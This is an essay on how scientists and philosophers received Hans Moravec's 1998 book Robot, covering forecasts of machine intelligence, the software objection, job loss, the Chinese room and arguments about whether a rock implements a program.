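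Oxford University Press published the book as *Robot* in November 1998, about five years later than Moravec had first predicted. That month Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, recommended it to a mailing list as a good record of the field. But he had misgivings about the last third, where Moravec speculated about computers in wormholes and what makes something a simulation. Burch thought the novelist Greg Egan had made such ideas more entertaining.

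## Scientists and engineers on Robot, 1999 to 2001

John Casti of the Santa Fe Institute reviewed *Robot* together with Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in *Nature* on 25 February 1999. In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, Casti (1999) noted that about 99 per cent of all species are already extinct. If Kurzweil and Moravec are right, he wrote, human beings will stop being the leading intellect on Earth around the middle of the 21st century.

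Casti based the case for both books on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that in a process that builds on its own results, each advance brings the next one sooner. As an example, he wrote that engineers had needed ninety years to reach the first MIPS and now added another every day. He wrote that all the available evidence supported the law "completely", and that for anyone who accepts it, the replacement of humans by machines is "indeed imminent".

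That conclusion also depends on somebody writing programs that can see, plan and learn, which Casti didn't discuss. His evidence concerns how many instructions a computer can carry out, and a faster computer running an old program mostly gives the same answers sooner. He didn't question whether or when the machines would come. He took no side on whether people should want them, calling Moravec's offer of immortality either "a science-fiction nightmare or a utopian fantasy: take your pick", and he recommended both books.

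James Case, an independent consultant in Baltimore, was harder to convince. He reviewed *Robot* in *Progress in Robotics*, published on 16 May 2000 in SIAM News, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Case (2000) found little in the history of artificial intelligence to support Moravec's thesis but thought the defence of it "worth pondering".

Bonnie Holte Bennett reviewed *Robot* for *AI Magazine*, and Peter Asaro reviewed it for the philosophical journal *Minds and Machines* in the five-page *Hans Moravec, Robot. Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (2001). The newsletter of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, also published a review on 30 March 1999. Moravec's *Book Reviews of Robot* includes the newsletter's review but not Bennett's or Asaro's. The catalogue entries for Asaro's review have no abstract, and any count of objections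 has to leave out all three reviews.

### Whether faster computers bring better programs

The main objection to the feasibility of Moravec's predictions is that having the hardware does not provide the software. John McCarthy at Stanford and David Ross in *Extropy* had argued along these lines. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the point seriously, treating the brain's computing power and the creation of the software as separate problems, but still made a case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence by about 2033.

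Rob Kling raised an economic version of the objection. On 6 March 1999 he held a symposium at Indiana University on three books, by Moravec, Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than 300 people came. Gary Chapman, who ran a technology project at the University of Texas, described it in his Los Angeles Times column *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* Kling asked of superintelligent machines, "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" He argued that companies pay for machines that do limited jobs, and that a manufacturer who wants a robotic arm has no use for a robot with opinions.

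Kling also complained that the books ignored people's dependence on "dumb" systems, citing the year 2000 problem. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs might treat 2000 as 1900. This example supports the software objection, because computers had become vastly more powerful since programmers adopted the habit, but people still had to find and rewrite the faulty code.

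Moravec had a reasonable answer to the economic point. In his synopsis of *Robot*, he argued that each technical step would probably benefit the people who made and used the robots. A machine with a lizard's abilities could sell as a cleaner, and the profits could help pay for one with a mouse's. General-purpose machines can also succeed commercially because makers can sell the same model to everyone, as the personal computer had shown. Kling was probably right that nobody was ordering a superintelligence in 1999, but Moravec's argument didn't require such orders until the last stage, when employers would want robots that could replace managers.

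Moravec (1998) answered the software objection mainly with history, arguing in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that artificial intelligence tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Case retold the story of the long standstill in computing power behind this claim. In the 1950s, intelligence reports had suggested that the Soviet Union was also pursuing artificial intelligence, so the American military funded the field generously and gave researchers the biggest computers available. Researchers lost much of that access once the field was no longer a priority. They had also mistakenly believed that 1 MIPS would be enough even for movement and hand-eye coordination, the tasks for which evolution has equipped people best.

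In the synopsis, Moravec credited much of the previous decade's success to computers about 100 times more powerful than before. Case described several of these successes. A program at Argonne National Laboratory had settled a Boolean algebra conjecture that had been open for more than fifty years. In the summer of 1995 another program, RALPH, steered a vehicle from Washington to San Diego, staying in control more than 98 per cent of the time.

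Chess was Moravec's best evidence, because a programmer can run the same program on a slow computer and a fast one and see that it usually plays better on the fast one. But programmers had known since the 1950s that a chess program should use extra speed to look further ahead, and much the same is true of searching for a proof. Nobody had a comparable method for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. More speed would let the robot process the camera's picture in time, but somebody still had to work out how it should recognise a saucepan.

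RALPH is better evidence on this point because it had to interpret camera images. But at the average speed Case reported, just over 100 kilometres an hour, 2 per cent of the time on a drive of that length is most of an hour, and a person who needed help for that long would not be considered fit to drive.

Case also wrote that several dozen small companies started building robots in the 1980s, and that a few survived by selling perhaps a dozen a year at $25,000 each, mostly to research groups. Some of the machines patrolled warehouses or delivered hospital meals for years. One was taken out of service within a month because it fell down a staircase in a clearly marked "no robot zone". Case wrote that robots able to learn a route quickly and follow it safely had been harder to design than anyone expected, yet Moravec "insists that such products will soon be available".

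### Evolution as evidence

Moravec's other reply was that nature had already solved the software problem. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), Carlo Bertocchini of the online shop Robot Books asked whether human-level robots would always seem thirty years away, like fusion power. Moravec answered that small-scale controlled fusion does not occur in nature, so it might be impossible. But he said every person is evidence that a few kilograms of matter can be intelligent, and that evolution produced this intelligence in about a billion small steps.

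Unless brains do something computers can't, this is a strong reply to anyone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible. Penrose thought brains did, but Moravec told Bertocchini that he knew of "no credible hint" of it, and that a powerful enough computer with the right programs could imitate any arrangement of neurons.

It is much weaker as a reply to someone who thinks writing the programs will take two centuries. In the synopsis, Moravec compared intelligent robots with aeroplanes, which also imitate something that already exists in nature. But people watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Birds proved that flight was possible but gave no indication of when engineers would manage it.

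Moravec thought evolution did supply a timetable. He judged that the most complex machines of fifty years earlier had behaved more simply than bacteria, and that the best machines of his own day approached the lowest vertebrates. Life had taken more than 500 million years to make the same advance, so technology was moving about 10 million times faster. Case explained that each of the four generations of robots repeats a stage of brain evolution that lasted roughly 100 million years, and so takes ten years at 10 million times the speed.

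Moravec told Bertocchini that even this was probably too slow, because each step in the evolutionary record had taken about half as long as the one before. If engineers needed ten years to get from a lizard to a mouse, they would need five more to reach a monkey and another two and a half to reach a human. Starting in 2010, they would finish around 2028 instead of 2040. This fits his remark that "vigorous young developers" might get there in less than thirty years.

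The calculation is only as reliable as Moravec's comparison between animals and machines, which he made largely by judgment. Penrose had already objected that no robot could do what a spider does. A robot might also match an insect at avoiding obstacles but fall far short of it at finding food or repairing itself. If machines had advanced only half as far by 1998 as Moravec thought, technology had been progressing at half the speed, and the remaining stages would take twice as long. Even if his comparison was correct, engineers might not reproduce reasoning as quickly as they had reproduced simple movement.

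Given what people could know in 1999, Moravec had a good answer to those who thought decades of disappointment showed the project was hopeless, but much less of one for those who accepted the goal and doubted the schedule. He partly admitted this in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, where he wrote that artificial minds for household and other working robots had been "frustratingly out of reach, despite the arrival of powerful computers".

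Case approached the software problem through Lady Lovelace's objection that computers do only what people program them to do. He found it the most persuasive of the nine objections to thinking machines that Moravec tried to refute. If it means that a programmer has to foresee everything, nobody could ever write the software for a human-level robot, but Moravec's robots are supposed to avoid this problem by learning. Case was more impressed by Garry Kasparov, who after losing to Deep Blue described the winning side as people usually describe a devious human opponent. Case wondered at what point it becomes pointless to deny that computers think. He also thought Moravec's argument depended heavily on Turing's test, though he did not object to it.

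### The megabyte-per-MIPS rule

Moravec had checked his retina estimate with a rule about memory. Case explained the rule using a series of Apple computers that all ran at the same speed.

| Macintosh | Speed | Memory | Megabytes per MIPS | How it seemed to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ½ MIPS | ⅛ megabyte | ¼ | Very fast |
| "Fat Mac" | ½ MIPS | ½ megabyte | 1 | Tolerable, with larger programs |
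| Plus | ½ MIPS | 1 megabyte | 2 | Lethargic |
| Classic | ½ MIPS | 4 megabytes | 8 | Slow |

Customers want enough memory to run large programs but dislike waiting for a slow processor to work through that memory. According to Case, manufacturers who surveyed their customers therefore settled on roughly one megabyte for each MIPS. A 1 MIPS processor carries out a million instructions a second, and a megabyte holds about a million bytes, so at this ratio a computer can process every byte in its memory once in about a second, while the Classic would have needed eight seconds.

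Moravec thought the rule also held for animals. When he applied it to the memory in the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, he got 100 trillion instructions a second, the same figure he had got from the retina.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The rule for computers reflects how long customers are willing to wait, and there is no obvious reason why brains should follow it. A brain has no central processor that works through its memory byte by byte, since the synapses that store information also pass signals on. This weakens one possible argument for applying the rule to brains, that an animal with more memory than it can use in time is carrying useless weight. If each synapse handles ten signals a second and imitating each signal takes one instruction, the total is 1,000 trillion instructions a second, ten times Moravec's figure. A tenfold error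 doesn't look large on his chart of machines and animals because equal distances on it stand for equal multiples.

Critics could have proved Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power badly wrong without changing his dates for hardware much. If computing power doubled every year, as he believed it now did, a tenfold underestimate would delay those dates by only a little over three years. A mistake about the software would matter far more, because he had no curve from which to calculate how long the programs would take to develop.

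Case reported the rule without testing it. He took his forecast, that a machine with the power of a brain would be available by about 2020, from Moravec's chart of what a thousand dollars would buy. The forecast depended on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, lasting a little beyond its expected end in 2012. Moravec told Bertocchini that hardware cheap enough to use would arrive in about 2025.

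Hal Finney wrote on a mailing list in November 1999 that Moravec's forecasts had slipped by at least ten years. He found it funny that Moravec now expected human levels of intelligence by 2040, when *Mind Children* had predicted enough computing power for it in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030.

He was comparing two different things, because the older dates are for computers and the new one is for finished robots. Moravec told Bertocchini that the date for affordable hardware had moved earlier, from 2030 to about 2025, but that he now allowed ten years for each stage between lizard and human being, which put the robots at 2040. By 1998, then, he expected engineers to have brain-scale computers about fifteen years before they had a robot that could do what a person can do. Moravec was conceding something to the software objection, although he said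 only that he had become "conservative in my old age".

Finney questioned when the machines would arrive, while Kling came closer to questioning whether anyone would build them. In his last two sentences, Case noted, as Moravec had, that long-term forecasts of technology have consistently been too cautious, and he suspected that Moravec had avoided that mistake "with room to spare". He could have meant that the robots would come later than Moravec thought or that they would never do everything he promised. Case's opening remark about the record of artificial intelligence suggests some of both, but he didn't argue for either.

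### Case on unemployment

Waldrop had complained in 1989 that *Mind Children* offered very little on employment. *Robot* covered the subject more fully, and Case found that material far more interesting than the later chapters on time travel and matter a trillion times denser than normal. He wrote that readers could doubt that robots would write beautiful sonnets and still agree that they would soon be able to run factories without people. Those factories would make cheap, high-quality goods and leave human labour "all but useless". He expected most workers to become "unemployable at any wage" well within Moravec's forty years, and thought the book worth reading for that warning alone.

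"At any wage" is a strong claim, because cheaper machines often leave people with other work to do, and workers can sometimes keep their jobs by accepting less pay. For nobody to hire a person at any wage, robots would have to do every job that person could do for less than it costs the person to live. Case was in effect predicting very cheap and fairly versatile machines, which seems slightly inconsistent with the delivery robot at the bottom of the stairs. But his prediction requires much less than human equivalence, since a machine can put a welder out of work without being able to hold a conversation.

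Case disagreed with Moravec about who would lose their jobs first. Moravec pictured the world's workers as a triangle, with most of them in low-paid, low-skilled jobs at the base and a small elite at the top. He expected robots to enter at the bottom and push people upwards until all of them had been pushed out of the top. Case replied that computers and machine tools were already taking over the work of middle managers and skilled production workers, opening a gap between the best-paid jobs and the worst-paid.

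Case argued that the remaining jobs were either too sensitive or complex for existing machines or not worth building a machine to do. Surgery might be an example of the first kind, and clearing tables of the second. As machines improved, they would displace people at both ends of the triangle. This corrects Moravec's picture, which implies that workers can protect themselves for a time by training for the next job up. If Case was right, that job might have just disappeared.

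Case also thought poor countries would suffer. Most of them seemed to have no advantage except cheap labour, and robots would remove its remaining value. Manufacturers could then move their factories back to the rich countries where they sold their goods.

Moravec was more cheerful about life without work. He argued that people are well suited to leisure, since Stone Age villagers typically worked only two to four hours a day, and suggested that developed nations copy the oil-rich states of the Persian Gulf. Foreign workers there do the work that robots would do, while citizens enjoy free education, lifelong health care, undemanding government jobs and early retirement. Case added that such societies face a threat only from neighbouring countries, whose poor majorities are less content with the arrangement. Case didn't connect this with his point about cheap labour, but if robots bring the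 factories home, the countries that lose them could become discontented neighbours of this kind.

### Questions about safety

Neither Casti nor Case asked whether the machines would be safe. Casti quoted Moravec's assurance that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values" but did not ask how anyone would arrange that. Case remarked that once robots design and build their own successors, how they will look and act is "anyone's guess". If so, nobody can promise that they will be harmless, but Case seems to have meant the remark as a curiosity, and he described no one as a threat except the Gulf states' neighbours.

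Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas, came closest to a warning among the critics Chapman quoted in his column on the Indiana symposium. He told Chapman that artificial intelligence was one of the greatest scientific challenges of the day and that people had a duty to investigate the mind. But he said that knowing how to split atoms didn't mean we should build a nuclear arsenal that could destroy life. He added that perhaps people should know about the machines in these books the way they know not to touch a hot stove.

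The comparison implies that intelligent machines could do enormous harm, and that scientists can study a thing without building it. It is not a complete argument that the machines would be dangerous, since a nuclear arsenal does nothing until people use it. In the remarks Chapman printed, Kuipers didn't say whether he feared what people would do with the machines or what the machines would do by themselves.

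Bertocchini, who sold robot books and kits, asked more directly than either reviewer how likely a "War Against the Robots" was and whether there should be limits on development. He meant a war started by people who would rather fight than bow out, and neither he nor Moravec considered that the robots might start it. Moravec answered that few people would object to steadily greater wealth for steadily less work. He said the machines would be "tame", with supporting people as their most basic motivation, and that a war against them would be a war against society.

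Moravec said that competition between individuals, companies and countries made it practically impossible to stop machines from evolving, and had done for 10,000 years, so it was better to steer their evolution. He relied on the same competition to ensure that improved machines beat older ones. But the tame robots have to spend part of their effort looking after retired humans, so a rival without that duty would have an advantage unless somebody enforced the rules. Three years earlier he had admitted to Platt that such an arrangement was unstable, but he did not tell Bertocchini this.

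## Philosophers on Robot, and Moravec's answers

Colin McGinn, a philosopher at Rutgers University, reviewed *Robot* in The New York Times Book Review on 3 January 1999, together with the books by Kurzweil and Gershenfeld that Kling's symposium discussed two months later. According to the news service Tech Monitor, McGinn complained in the review, "Hello, HAL", that all three books relied too much on the Turing test and assumed that people could build a conscious machine although nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn thought this ignorance would matter however powerful computers became, so his objection did not depend on whether Moravec's hardware figures were right.

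### The Turing test and behaviourism

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if a computer can pass for a person in a written conversation, people should grant that it is intelligent. McGinn dismissed the test as an application of behaviourism, which he said even psychologists had long since abandoned. Behaviourists held, roughly, that having a mind is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. The usual objection is that pain can't simply be behaviour, because people can hide pain and actors can fake it.

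That is a good reason not to define a mind by its behaviour, but behaviour might still be evidence of one, as smoke is evidence of fire. People can't observe one another's experience directly, so they rely on what others say and do. Moravec could treat passing the Turing test as evidence of a mind without being a behaviourist.

John Searle, whose position Penrose had set beside his own in 1990, answered this in The New York Review of Books of 20 May 1999. He argued that once you know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence that it is conscious. Nobody thinks an answering machine feels regret when it says it is sorry to have missed your call, because everyone knows it is playing a recording. But a machine that composes its own answers is not playing a recording, and knowing how it works is a reason to discount its behaviour only if shuffling symbols can never amount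 to thinking.

McGinn's complaint about ignorance is fair against anyone who promises conscious robots by 2040, but it doesn't show that such robots are impossible. Engineers might make a conscious machine without understanding how, just as people baked bread for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. But unlike the bakers, who could see that the dough had risen, the engineers would not be able to see whether they had succeeded.

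McGinn shared Waldrop and Leithauser's objection that Moravec took machine consciousness for granted, but he also went further. In his letter of reply, Moravec quotes him as calling Searle's "Chinese room" a "devastating" argument against machine understanding. If the argument works, running a program is never enough for a mind, so by endorsing it McGinn was making the full consciousness objection. Neither the letter nor Tech Monitor's report mentions any complaint from him about dates, the survival of downloaded people, the desirability of succession or danger. Both are brief, so he may have touched on some of these.

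### The Chinese room

Searle devised the argument in response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained information about what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the computer literally understood the story.

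In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined carrying out a computer program himself. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for which Chinese symbols to hand back when he receives certain others, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about it, and the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the story.

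He then imagines that the people outside also send in stories and questions in English. His answers in both languages look equally good to them, although he understands only the English and produces the Chinese by matching shapes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
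2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that some machines can think. But he argued that running a program is not enough to give a machine the brain's power to cause mental states.

### Fifty thousand years for a second of talk

Moravec replied to McGinn four days after the review. In his *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999), he wrote that computer scientists find the Chinese room absurd. He estimated that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes for each second of genuinely intelligent conversation. The person would be a cog in "a vast paper machine", and the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. Moravec saw no reason for it to also be in the person's brain.

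He didn't explain the 50,000-year figure, and it looks too low by his own estimate of the brain's power. In *Robot* he put the brain at 100 trillion instructions a second. A person carrying out one instruction a second, without sleeping, would need about three million years to carry out 100 trillion. Finishing in 50,000 years would take about sixty instructions a second, unless conversation uses only about a sixtieth of the brain. Kurzweil, in his own letter about Searle, wrote of "millions of years".

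Neither number alone damages Searle's argument. He argued that shuffling symbols doesn't produce meaning, even over billions of steps, and he told Kurzweil in the May exchange that he had never claimed anyone could carry out all those steps. Moravec also had little basis for objecting to the room's slowness, because he believed a simulated mind would have the same experiences at any speed.

The number does make the story less persuasive. Searle's readers are likely to picture a man at a desk with a rule book and some slips of paper, and it seems obvious that nothing in such a room understands Chinese. Billions of notes changing over many thousands of years are much harder to picture, and readers have less reason to trust their intuition about what such a system could do. This is a reason to doubt Searle's conclusion, though it doesn't suggest that the slips of paper understand anything.

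Moravec's claim about where the understanding lies is more important. Philosophers call it the systems reply, and Searle had discussed it in 1980. It holds that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the man, the rules and the notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle added that he was almost embarrassed to give this answer, because he found it so implausible that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could do so in combination with "bits of paper".

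But the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether something inside him understands it. Suppose someone asks him in Chinese where he lives and what he had for breakfast. As the philosopher David Cole has pointed out, the answers won't be Searle's. They will express memories and opinions that the program supplies, and Searle won't know what they are. If running the program does create a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is separate from Searle's, though in the same head, so asking Searle whether he understands won't reveal whether it does. Kurzweil similarly wrote that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

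So the systems reply does defeat Searle's argument as a proof, because his failure to understand Chinese doesn't imply that running the program has created no understanding. But the reply doesn't show that there is any, and Searle complained that its supporters simply insisted there must be. Cole's questions show only that if someone understands, it isn't Searle. Moravec wrote as though pointing to the paper were enough to show that the understanding existed.

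The letter leaves out what philosophers call the robot reply, which would have suited a roboticist better. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Moravec among those who have endorsed it at some time. Its supporters concede that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but suggest that one with cameras and arms might learn, much as a child does, by looking at hamburgers and picking them up. Searle thought this changed nothing, because the cameras would only send more numbers into the room, perhaps on a ticker tape, and the man would have more symbols to shuffle without knowing that they came from a camera.

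Moravec presented the disagreement as a "chasm" between traditional philosophy of mind and the new sciences. This describes the two sides poorly, because philosophers had been making his point against Searle, known as the systems reply, for almost twenty years. Moravec himself named Daniel Dennett as an ally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia credits the reply to several other philosophers, including Ned Block, Jack Copeland and Jerry Fodor.

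### Patterns and who reads them

Moravec thought that philosophers like McGinn and Searle couldn't accept that mere patterns have real meaning. He wrote that computer scientists deal with such meanings daily. The same pattern in a computer's memory may represent a number one day and text or sound the next. It may represent a pressure in a weather simulation, or a belief or a goal in a robot's program.

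These examples support Searle's view as much as Moravec's. The pattern in the weather simulation is a pressure because a meteorologist reads it as one, and Searle could say the same of the robot's beliefs. He made a very similar argument in his review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999. He argued that mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks of them, while money and football games exist only because conscious people treat certain things as money and football. He put computation in the second group, because a computer is an electronic circuit with rapidly changing voltages, and it adds two and two only because someone interprets the voltages as numbers.

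Searle also imagined a man who doesn't know how to play chess but wins games by following a chess program's rule book, unaware that the symbols he handles stand for positions on a board. Moravec had counted Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as support for his estimate of the brain's power, but Searle said it had no relevance at all to human psychology. He thought expecting consciousness from a computer that simulates a brain was as foolish as expecting to feed a pizza to a computer that simulates digestion.

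The stomach comparison is less helpful than it looks, because it doesn't show whether consciousness is more like digestion or more like calculation. A simulated stomach doesn't digest pizza, but a simulated calculation is a calculation, and a simulated chess player produces real chess moves.

Moravec answered in a second letter, dated 25 March on Kurzweil's website, two weeks before the issue's cover date. *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999) repeats much of his letter to the *Times*, including the 50,000 years, but adds an account of where inner experience comes from. Searle accepted that an observer can usefully describe a humanlike machine as having thoughts and feelings, but thought that only people have them intrinsically, whether or not anyone describes them that way. Moravec replied that the abilities we attribute to people include the ability to make attributions,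 and that a machine with this ability can attribute beliefs, feelings and consciousness to itself. He argued that it then has an inner life "independent of outside observers' attributions", because it is its own observer.

This is ingenious but seems circular. To attribute a feeling to yourself, you must already be able to mean something, and Searle denied that a computer can. He wrote in his review that he could easily program his computer to print "I am conscious". On his view, the computer would not be attributing consciousness to itself, because the words mean nothing without a reader.

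Moravec could have broken the circle by pointing to what the patterns do. When a robot's record of its low batteries sends it to the charger, the record affects the robot whether or not a programmer reads it. So the record is, in a sense, about the batteries independently of any observer, though this leaves open whether the robot feels hungry. This answer would also have separated robots from ordinary objects, which contain nothing that works this way. But Moravec didn't want to separate them, and in both letters he accepted the possibility that rocks have minds.

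The New York Review of Books printed Kurzweil's letter and Searle's reply on 20 May, but the exchange contains nothing from Moravec. As a result, Searle's reply addresses Moravec's points only where Kurzweil had also made them, and doesn't discuss self-attribution or rocks.

### Holt on penicillin for a bicycle

Jim Holt had raised the problem of minds in ordinary objects several months earlier, in the mocking piece on *Robot* that Lingua Franca published in the autumn of 1998 and Moravec put on his web page. In *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, Holt (1998) divided the book into a sober account of robotics and a "lotus-eating exercise" in speculation about the future and the nature of reality. He rather enjoyed the second part, though he said it sometimes made his flesh creep.

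Holt thought the sober part came as a relief, because people who hadn't been following artificial intelligence had missed so little. In 1970 *Life* magazine had called Shakey, a box on wheels built at Stanford, "the first electronic person". At its best, it could move haltingly down a straight corridor. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. According to Holt, the results almost three decades later were some wastebasket-sized robots wandering around universities and about a hundred thousand industrial robots doing jobs like spot welding.

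He gave three reasons for the slow progress. The first was that matching the brain's computing power would take a few dozen copies of Deep Blue, though he allowed that this problem might be temporary. The second, which he considered more formidable, was software. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, but no computer could move the pieces from square to square, as any child can. The third was that he saw no profit in building a robot to do what people can already do.

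Holt added a software difficulty that the engineers reviewing *Robot* hadn't discussed, known as the frame problem. The simplest everyday inference may depend on almost anything a person knows. If you carry a cup of tea into the next room, the tea and the spoon go with it, the saucer may not, and the colour of the walls stays the same. People don't have to think about this, but a programmer who tries to write it all down soon has an explosive number of interacting facts, and so restricts the program to a small "frame" of relevant ones. Holt wrote that this restriction is why the best medical program would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle.

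The example shows why success within a narrow subject was poor evidence that a general-purpose robot was close. It doesn't rule out a program with common sense, and Moravec expected his third generation of robots to acquire some by rehearsing tasks in a simulated world instead of reasoning from lists of facts. Holt had "the gravest doubts" about the forecasts but set them aside to follow Moravec further. These objections concern feasibility, except for a milder one about timing in Holt's remarks on hardware.

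He described the end of capitalism and the blurring of one person into another without saying that either would be a loss. He didn't ask whether downloading would kill the patient, or suggest that the robots might be dangerous. He compared downloading to the ancient cult of Orpheus, whose followers believed that the body ties down a soul that belongs among the stars. He ended by lamenting, not very seriously, that he would probably die too soon to take part. His remaining objection, and his best, concerns consciousness.

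### How to read a program in a rock

Moravec believed that a mind could move from a brain to a computer, so he had to believe that the material doesn't matter as long as the right program is running. Philosophers call this kind of view functionalism. Hilary Putnam, who had helped develop it, later turned against it. In 1988 he offered a proof that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind, which would mean that even a rock has a mind if running the right program is enough for one.

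The philosopher David Chalmers explains the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms jostle and light and gravity from outside disturb it. We can divide those seven minutes into seven numbered stages. To find in the rock a very simple machine that switches back and forth between two states, A and B, we count stages 1, 3, 5 and 7 as state A and the others as state B. The rock then goes through the machine's states in the right order. If we match the stages to different states, the same rock counts as the controller of a traffic light.

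| Minute beginning | Stage of the rock | Read as the two-state machine | Read as a traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1 | A | Green |
| 12:01 | 2 | B | Amber |
| 12:02 | 3 | A | Red |
| 12:03 | 4 | B | Green |
| 12:04 | 5 | A | Amber |
| 12:05 | 6 | B | Red |
| 12:06 | 7 | A | Green |

The method also works for much longer programs if there are enough stages. Holt used a waterfall instead of a rock. He suggested treating its states as an endless series of random numbers, which someone with the right key could read as the positions of the planets, the complete works of Shakespeare or the workings of a neighbour's mind. He concluded that unless we are willing to say that waterfalls are conscious, we should give up the idea that computation alone creates minds.

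An obvious suspicion is that the key supplies all the information about the mind. To read the neighbour's mind in the waterfall, you would first have to write out everything that happens in that mind, in order, and then pair each item with a state of the water. You would learn nothing about the neighbour that you hadn't put into the key, because the waterfall would supply only a sequence of states.

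Chalmers turned this suspicion into an exact objection. A program determines what would happen under other conditions as well as what happens on one run. A calculator that shows 4 when you enter 2 + 2 is adding only if it would have shown 5 had you entered 2 + 3. Putnam's list covers only what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07. If a passing cloud had cooled the rock slightly at 12:03, the rock would have gone into some other state that the list doesn't cover. So the rock isn't running the program, even though it went through the same steps as the program does on one run.

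Chalmers found that Putnam's argument can be repaired to meet the objection. Suppose one part of the rock ticks through its states reliably whatever the weather, and another part, such as a scratch on the surface, stays in whichever position it is put. The scratch's positions can then stand for different starting points, and a longer list can cover what would have happened from each. Such a rock runs every program of Putnam's simple kind, which has no inputs and treats each state as a single undivided item. Chalmers therefore argued that a mind needs a richer sort of program, with inputs and many parts that affect one another. Few physical systems would meet those requirements by accident.

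Holt's choice between accepting conscious waterfalls and rejecting the computational view of mind therefore left out a third possibility, which Chalmers had published two years earlier. Moravec could have said that a robot's parts affect one another in the way its program requires, and that a waterfall's parts don't. He could then have kept his claim that minds can be downloaded without accepting that waterfalls are conscious.

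### Why Moravec accepted the conclusion

Moravec chose the waterfalls, and he explains this position in the last chapter of *Robot*. McGinn had called that chapter "bizarre and incomprehensible". Moravec replied that someone who rejects the first step of an argument will naturally have trouble with the second, third and fourth.

Moravec set out the argument more briefly in *Existence as Ascription* (1999). Suppose an experimenter builds a conscious program that lives in a virtual world, and a translating box for talking to it. The experimenter is then killed and the box destroyed. The computer keeps running, but nobody suspects that there is anyone inside. Years later someone finds the notes and builds a new box, and the program recounts its life in the meantime. Moravec thought the program had obviously existed all along, because it was observing itself. But if a mind can exist in an interpretation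 that nobody outside has discovered, he saw no way to exclude any interpretation that contains a self-aware observer, including interpretations of rocks, and he wrote that this was "fine by me."

The story is a good argument that an unobserved computer can contain a mind, but a poor argument that a rock can. When the new box is connected, the program can answer questions that nobody had thought of when the box was built, because the computer has been running throughout. A box that produced a life story from a rock would already have to contain the whole life story.

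Moravec saw this difficulty and tried to argue it away in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), which he first published in the magazine *Telepolis* in 1996. A book can respond to its reader if it has instructions to turn to one page for answer A and another for answer B. Any robot or human being, he argued, is mathematically equivalent to an enormous book of this kind, with a response for everything that could happen to it. He also argued that there is no clear point at which a translation becomes too complicated to count. People who dismiss a foreign language as gibberish turn out to be wrong when someone learns it, and he thought cleverer minds than ours may likewise find meaning in what we take for noise.

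Moravec went on to argue that, with a suitable book, a ticking clock can simulate a world, and that even the clock is unnecessary because a reader can turn the pages at any speed. If no machinery is needed, he reasoned, the simulated world must exist without it. He therefore adopted the view, which he traced to Plato, that mathematical objects are real whether or not anything physical corresponds to them. He counted minds among these objects and described a brain, a robot or a novel as "just a way of peeking at them".

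Holt called Moravec a panpsychist, someone who believes that all matter is conscious. Moravec's view is odder, because he thinks minds don't need matter at all. A rock contains a mind only in the sense that it contains every statue a sculptor might carve from it.

In his letter about Searle's review, Moravec defended the view, writing that strange consequences don't refute an idea. He argued that the minds in rocks are too deeply hidden to affect anyone's life, so nobody should expect to notice them. He also pointed out that millions of people already play in virtual worlds that exist only as interpretations of what happens in a few silicon chips. But a game console, unlike a rock, is built to respond when the player presses a button, and this is the difference Chalmers thought important.

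This idea makes Moravec's promise of conscious robots nearly worthless, which is a more serious problem than its strangeness, since a strange idea can be correct. Waldrop had worried that robots could hardly be our heirs if they had no experience. Moravec could now assure him that they would have it, but only in a sense in which a doorstop has it too. Moravec wrote in the 1998 essay that any mechanism, including the human brain, can be interpreted either as having a mind or as mindless, and that the first interpretation is usually more convenient for a machine that acts as if it has feelings.

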